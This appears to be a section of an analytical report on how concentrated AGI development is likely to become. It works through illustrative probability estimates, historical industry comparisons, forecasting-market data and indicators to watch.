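Keeping several centres of power has more benefits than scenarios of chaos suggest. Competition gives people access to better AI at lower prices, and outsiders with capable AI of their own can resist a developer or government that abuses its position. Competitors may also improve safety by testing one another's systems and by publishing safety research to look more responsible. Forethought argues that, over the longer term, a world with many influential groups is more likely to explore different ways of living before committing to one.

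In RAND's coalition scenario, wide access to AGI lets ordinary organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks more cheaply. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also argues for spreading capability.

Some of these benefits require only a few developers. Going from one project to three creates rivals that can expose misconduct and compete on price. But some of the dangers grow with each added developer, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. If each developer independently had a 2% chance a year of releasing something disastrous, the yearly risk would be 2% with one developer, about 6% with three and 45% with thirty. The 2% is invented, and the comparison exaggerates the danger if most of the thirty are far behind the frontier or if good defences are common. Even so, the arguments for a multipolar world support several developers more clearly than dozens.

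A world with a few rivals may not be safe either. In CFG's "Multipolar world" ending, three blocs (the United States, China and Europe) can't verify one another's promises and go from crisis to crisis. They share no market or court, so competition restrains them much less than it restrains companies.

How a world of many developers turns out depends heavily on whether defences spread as fast as the means of attack. In Plateau's violent ending, defences spread more slowly. Small companies suffer most from the attacks and have to buy protection from the developers of closed models, so the spread of open models creates a lucrative new market for those developers.

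## How to compare the likelihood of the scenarios

RAND and CFG gave no probabilities for their scenarios, so readers who want to know which futures are more likely have to estimate the probabilities themselves. A workable method is to define the outcomes so that exactly one will happen, assign a probability to each premise, and compare the result with the history of similar industries and with published forecasts. The numbers are partly guesswork, but writing them down makes it easier to see where two people disagree.

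### Three outcomes at one date

Suppose that some developer eventually trains AGI. Two years after it finishes, one of three things will be true:

- One actor: only one organisation has trained AGI or could do so within a year.
- A few actors: two to five independent organisations have done it or could.
- Many actors: six or more have done it or could.

The three probabilities must add up to 1. They leave out futures in which nobody ever trains AGI.

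The answer depends heavily on the date chosen. By the earlier waiting-time formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could repeat the leader's training run within two years. The same world could therefore have two capable actors on the day AGI arrives and a dozen two years later. Someone who expects the leader to build something far better within months should choose an earlier date, because the other developers would catch up too late to matter.

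### An example with invented numbers

The probabilities below are only illustrations. Each one assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI-scale training costs more than all but a few can pay | 0.7 |
| Commercial revenue sustains those few but not many others | 0.7 |
| Investors, lenders or states cover what revenue does not | 0.7 |
| Others can't reach the same capability before the lead matters | 0.5 |

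Multiplying them gives the probability that economics alone produces a concentrated world in the way the argument describes:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.17

None of the premises looks unlikely, yet all four hold only about one time in six.

A government could also concentrate development by nationalising the leaders or licensing only a few companies. Suppose this has a probability of 0.15, whatever happens to the economic premises. A concentrated world then fails to appear only if both routes fail, so its probability is

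1 − (1 − 0.17) × (1 − 0.15) = 0.30

If the probability of the last premise rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability of the economic route rises to 0.27 and the total to 0.38. On the day AGI arrives, nobody has had time to catch up, so the last premise hardly applies. Without it, the economic route has a probability of 0.34 and the total is 0.44. Two people who agree on every premise could still reach totals of 0.44 and 0.30 because they have different dates in mind.

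### Why the remainder is not the chance of an open world

It would be a mistake to conclude that many actors have the remaining 0.70. A world of many developers has conditions of its own, and they need probabilities too:

| Condition, two years after the first AGI | Probability |
|---|---|
| The cost is within reach of at least six organisations | 0.65 |
| They can buy or rent enough chips | 0.8 |
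| They can learn or rediscover the methods | 0.8 |
| They expect to earn the money back, or a state pays | 0.7 |
| Governments allow it | 0.85 |

The 0.65 roughly follows from the earlier numbers. There is a 0.30 probability that AGI is cheap from the start, and in half of the remaining cases its cost falls in time. Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions gives 0.25.

The estimates of 0.30 for a concentrated world and 0.25 for an open one add up to 0.55. The remaining 0.45 covers futures that neither list describes. The clearest example is a funding bust, which would make the third premise of the economic argument false but might still leave only a few rich companies at the frontier.

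To include these futures, one can ask how likely concentration is after each premise fails:

| Case | Probability | Chance of a concentrated world in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is cheap | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| AGI is expensive, and revenue doesn't sustain the few | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Revenue sustains them, but outside money runs out | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| The money lasts, but others catch up in time | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
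| All four premises hold | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1.00 | | 0.41 |

Adding the government route as before raises the total from 0.41 to 0.50. The premises have the same probabilities as in the first calculation, which gave 0.30. The difference comes entirely from cases where the economic argument fails and concentration happens anyway.

In *Investment Bubbles Are A Feature Of Capitalism, Not A Bug*, Dowd reports that Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies thinks the AI boom will probably end in massive destruction of capital, with customers moving to cheaper Chinese open models. A reader who agrees might put the chance of concentration at 0.2 in both cases where money is short, which would lower the total from 0.50 to 0.40. But Wood's forecast only partly supports the lower figure, because customers can move to open models without any increase in the number of companies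 able to train the next model.

The concentrated half of the probability includes both one actor and a few. If two-thirds of government interventions create a single national project, and a tenth of the other concentrated futures have only one developer, the probabilities are about 0.14 for one actor, 0.36 for a few and 0.50 for many.

### Errors in the estimates

The premises depend on one another. If each of the four has a probability of 0.7 on its own, multiplying them as if they were independent gives 0.24. But suppose AI is equally likely to be very profitable or disappointing, and each premise has a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Each still averages 0.7, but if the premises are independent within each case, the chance that all four hold is 0.36. Estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true avoids this underestimate, though it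 takes some discipline.

One condition can also make another less likely. A training run that costs $525 billion would exclude most companies, but it would be much harder to finance than one that costs $80 billion. The government route also depends on the economic route, since politicians are more likely to intervene if a few companies already have a commanding lead. The economic route has a probability of 0.17 and the government route 0.15, so the total probability of concentration could be anywhere from 0.17, if governments intervene only where development is already concentrated, to 0.32, if they intervene only where it isn't.

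Dividing an argument into more steps makes it look weaker. If each step has a probability of 0.7, four steps give a combined probability of 0.24, while eight give 0.06. An opponent could make the economic argument look hopeless by splitting every premise in two and giving each half the same 0.7. A fair comparison therefore requires dividing the case for an open world just as finely.

Stories cause the opposite error, because added detail can make a scenario seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the next year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break for any reason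 is at least as likely as a break after an invasion. CFG's "Silicon blackmail" has a similar appeal. Its ban on open models, American threats and secret agreement between five companies fit together well, but each added event makes the whole story less likely.

Many forecasters are also overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% confidence ranges for their answers to 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. It was too early to score the answers, but he thought the readers were probably overconfident. Modest uncertainty about each input makes the result much more uncertain. If the first three premises could each be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the last from 0.3 to 0.8 and the government route from 0.05 to 0.3, even the simple calculation gives anything from 0.09 to 0.71.

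### What happened in comparable industries

| Industry | Number of firms over time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chip manufacture | more than 20 around 2000, three since 2018 | each generation of factories costs far more than the last |
| Large airliners | about half a dozen Western makers in the 1960s, two since 1997 | development costs are high and airlines buy few aircraft |
| American railways | hundreds in the 1880s, but seven groups with two-thirds of the track by 1906 | bankruptcies and mergers after repeated booms |
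| Cloud computing | one pioneer in 2006, many entrants by the early 2010s, three with over 60% of spending now | large fleets of data centres and the software to run them |
| Personal computers | hundreds by the 1990s, three with over half of sales now | anyone could buy standard parts, then margins became thin |

Chip manufacturing shows what the AI industry could become if costs keep rising and followers can't learn the leaders' methods. The American manufacturer GlobalFoundries stopped developing the newest generation of chips in 2018 because of the cost, and has made older kinds since. AI developers face a similar rise in spending. But much of a chip maker's knowledge lies in thousands of finely adjusted production steps, which rivals can't learn from published papers or by studying the finished chip. AI developers have learned from one another's papers and by querying one another's models,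 so a follower in AI can stay much closer to the leader.

The history of airliners shows that a good product may not be enough to keep a company in the market. Lockheed's TriStar was an advanced aircraft, but Lockheed sold too few to recover the development cost and stopped making airliners in the 1980s. Without governments, there would have been even fewer makers. European states supported Airbus from its start in 1970, and China's state-owned COMAC has had its own large airliner in service since 2023. State support could therefore increase the number of AI developers as well as reduce it. An airliner design can sell for decades, but an AI model may lead for only a few weeks, so an AI developer with a bad model has an earlier chance to recover if it can pay for the next one.

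Railways needed enormous investment before they earned much. At the height of the American boom in the early 1870s, annual spending reached nearly 5% of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). In Britain's earlier boom, Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of track between 1844 and 1847, and after the crash a few regional monopolies took over, according to Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* (2026). Consolidation can continue for a long time. CityNews' *Battle of the rail barons* (2026) describes a proposed merger among the six largest remaining North American freight railways. The head of a rival says the merged company would carry about 40% of American freight traffic.

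Railway monopolies were mostly regional, because a line from Chicago to Omaha doesn't compete with one from New York to Boston. An AI model can serve customers almost anywhere, so even a small number of developers compete for the same customers. Tracks also last for decades, much longer than chips. The railways had less money to fall back on, too. Fortune notes that until recently, the profits of large technology companies paid for much of the AI boom, and investors thought that would protect it from this kind of cycle.

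Goldstein and Salib emphasise that railways eventually lost much of their power. Lorries began competing with them in the 1920s, and mobile phones later did the same to fixed telephone lines. A new technology, such as a training method that needs few chips, could weaken today's AI developers in the same way. But lorries arrived decades after the railways had consolidated, and an AGI developer might need its lead for only a year or two.

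Cloud computing is the closest comparison because it involves some of the same companies and data centres. It also offers a precedent for open models. In 2010 NASA and the hosting company Rackspace released OpenStack, free software for running a cloud. HP built a public cloud on it and closed the service in 2016. The free software had removed one barrier to entry, but HP still had to match Amazon's scale and services. Companies that want to train the next AI model face a similar problem, even if they can use published model weights. But AI customers can switch providers more easily than cloud customers, who have to move their data and rewrite software, so the leading AI companies may be less secure than the leading cloud companies.

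Personal computers are a good example of a technology that spread to many producers. IBM built its 1981 PC largely from parts that other companies sold, including an Intel processor and Microsoft's operating system. Compaq and many others soon made compatible machines, and IBM sold its PC business in 2005. Much of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft, as it might go to Nvidia if there were many AI developers. But PC makers didn't have to design processors, so they resemble companies that adapt open-weight models more than companies that train new ones. The PC's history is therefore better evidence about access to AI than about its development.

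In most of these industries, a few companies ended up doing the most expensive work, and no industry was left with a single company worldwide, although TSMC comes close in advanced chips. This is evidence for a few actors over one, and weaker evidence for a few over many, because these are familiar examples of expensive industries and a fair sample would include some that stayed fragmented. Goldstein and Salib observe that airlines and power generation look like natural monopolies but turned out not to be. Consolidation also often took decades, while AGI could arrive before AI development settles into a stable structure.

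### Forecasts of the number of developers

Few surveys or forecasts address this subject directly. One exception is *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. According to Manifold, another forecasting site, there were four such labs in April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. By November 2025, the median forecast from 67 forecasters was six labs at the end of the year. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) lists the same forecast with an interquartile range of 4.6 to 8.1.

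Epoch AI counted five companies at the frontier of AI computing at about that time, which is close, although the definitions differ. Six is also the lowest number that counts as "many" here, so forecasts of five and six would fall into different categories despite describing almost the same world. It is therefore better to record the expected number of developers as well as the category.

Forecasters don't expect many newcomers. In June 2026, Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* listed a related question about how many companies would become leading labs before 2030 and within two years of their founding. The 41 forecasters gave 50% to none or one, 33% to two or three, and 12% to four or five, even though a lab counts as leading if it has carried out a training run only a hundredth the size of the largest ever. On the same page, 21 forecasters gave a 25% chance that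 someone would train an AGI on cheap hardware before 2040. That is some evidence against the premise about cost, but the cheap AGI might come years after an expensive one.

Metaculus users have also predicted which company will develop AGI first. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) had Alphabet at 35%, OpenAI at 21% and Anthropic at 18%. By June 2026, according to Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, Alphabet had 33%, Anthropic 26% and OpenAI 22%. The three companies' combined share had risen from 74% to 81%. Forecasters could give these answers whether they expected three roughly equal developers or were certain that one company would win everything but didn't know which. A better guide to extreme concentration is the 5% chance that 78 forecasters gave to one AI company dominating the economy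 five years after AGI. The chance of a single developer could be higher, because a company could be the only one able to train AGI and still not dominate the economy.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) takes a more mechanical approach, based on the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest released model. If that share is s, at most 1 ÷ s developers can train a model of the same size. In 2020, GPT-3 used 46% of the compute for the models Kumar and Manning tracked, so the limit was two developers. Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022, which raised the limit to six. By their figures for 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra used 37%, which lowered it to two again.

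Kumar and Manning forecast that between 2025 and 2028 developers would release 14 to 16 models a year trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far (90% range: 6 to 35). That would mean about 15 developers if each released one such model a year, but only five if each released three. They built in their expectation that more companies would train at the largest scale, so the forecast isn't independent evidence of that growth. Their examples of newcomers were xAI, Mistral and Inflection, but Microsoft had already hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

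Expert surveys provide even less evidence about how many developers there will be. The survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked who would produce digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience, in the ten years after the first one. The median answer was 65% for companies, 15% for governments, and 5% each for universities and open-source developers. These figures don't show how many companies would account for the 65%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that the wording of a question can change experts' answers substantially and that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI.

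### How earlier predictions have fared

Predictions of monopoly have not come true so far. In 2017, as Goldstein and Salib recall, Google was the obvious candidate. It had just invented the transformer and had more money and computing power than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. In 2023, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* inferred a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, but three years later several companies were still trading the lead. The weaker prediction, that only a few companies would train the best models, has held up well.

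Forecasters who expected frontier development to spread abroad were right. Metaculus users gave a probability of 83% to *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which resolved as yes in May 2024, 19 months before the deadline. A similar question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023), reached 85% and resolved as yes in September 2023. These two successes are weak evidence of how many developers there will be at the time of AGI, since a single lab was enough to resolve each question as yes.

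Predictions that the leaders would lose their advantage have been premature. In mid-2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking post by the software company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag of open models and found that it would reach zero in early December. Extending the line to January would put open models ahead of closed ones, so it is a poor guide to a gap that may level off. In October the best open model still lagged by six to seven months in hacking skills, though on a different test. The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would take the lead on a major public leaderboard. By July 2026 Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, where users compare anonymous answers, but none had taken and held first place.

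Success at forecasting AI's capabilities doesn't easily carry over to forecasting how concentrated its development will be. Epoch AI found that median forecasts of several 2025 benchmark scores were close to the results, except on one cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores from a trend, but a merger, a law or a bankruptcy can suddenly change the number of developers.

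### What to watch

| Indicator | Makes a concentrated world likelier | Makes a less concentrated world likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers within six months of the lead (three in June 2026, counting near-ties generously as four) | the number falls to one or two | it rises above five |
| Followers' lag on private tests and long tasks | it grows beyond a year | it stays short even when followers lose access to the leaders' models |
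| Age of the leader's best model when it is released | it grows from months to a year or more | it shrinks |
| Speed-up of research by AI | one developer speeds up much more than the rest | all speed up by similar amounts |
| Largest run's share of the year's training compute | above a third | below a tenth |
| Supply of chips | Nvidia or a government rations them | Huawei's chips sustain long frontier training runs |
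| Mergers and rescues | one frontier developer buys another | a company outside the frontier buys a failing developer |
| Government action | licences for a few, or a national project | public money for additional developers |

Some of these events, such as a merger of two leading developers or a national project, would mainly move probability from a few actors to one. In October 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 47% chance that two top AI labs would merge by the end of 2027. In August 2025, they gave a 45% chance that the United States or Britain would nationalise a frontier lab by 2035. These estimates are weak, but they suggest that the 0.15 for the government route in the example may be too low. The 45% and the 0.15 are not directly comparable, because nationalising one lab would still leave others free to continue.

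An earlier sign of government control would be a requirement that leading researchers hold security clearances. In June 2026, Metaculus put the chance that the United States would impose one at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028 at 44%. Clearances wouldn't reduce the number of developers by themselves, but they would make it harder for researchers to take methods to a new employer, especially a foreign one.

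A single indicator should usually change the probability of a concentrated world only a little. Suppose the followers' lag grows to a year, and this is twice as likely if the last premise is true (others can't catch up in time) as if it is false. The probability of that premise then rises from 0.5 to 0.67, but in the fuller calculation the probability of a concentrated world rises only from 0.50 to 0.54. This is because the last premise matters only in the third of cases where the other three hold.

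Leaderboard results justify even smaller adjustments. The State of AI Report checks whether a Chinese model's apparent win also holds in coding, reasoning and tasks with images. It also tracks whether developers outside China adopt Chinese open models by default. Such adoption would be evidence of wider access, but only indirect evidence of wider development.

Falling share prices and cheaper chips are harder to interpret, because a bust can help either the leaders or their followers. Changes in the two groups' research budgets would be a better guide.
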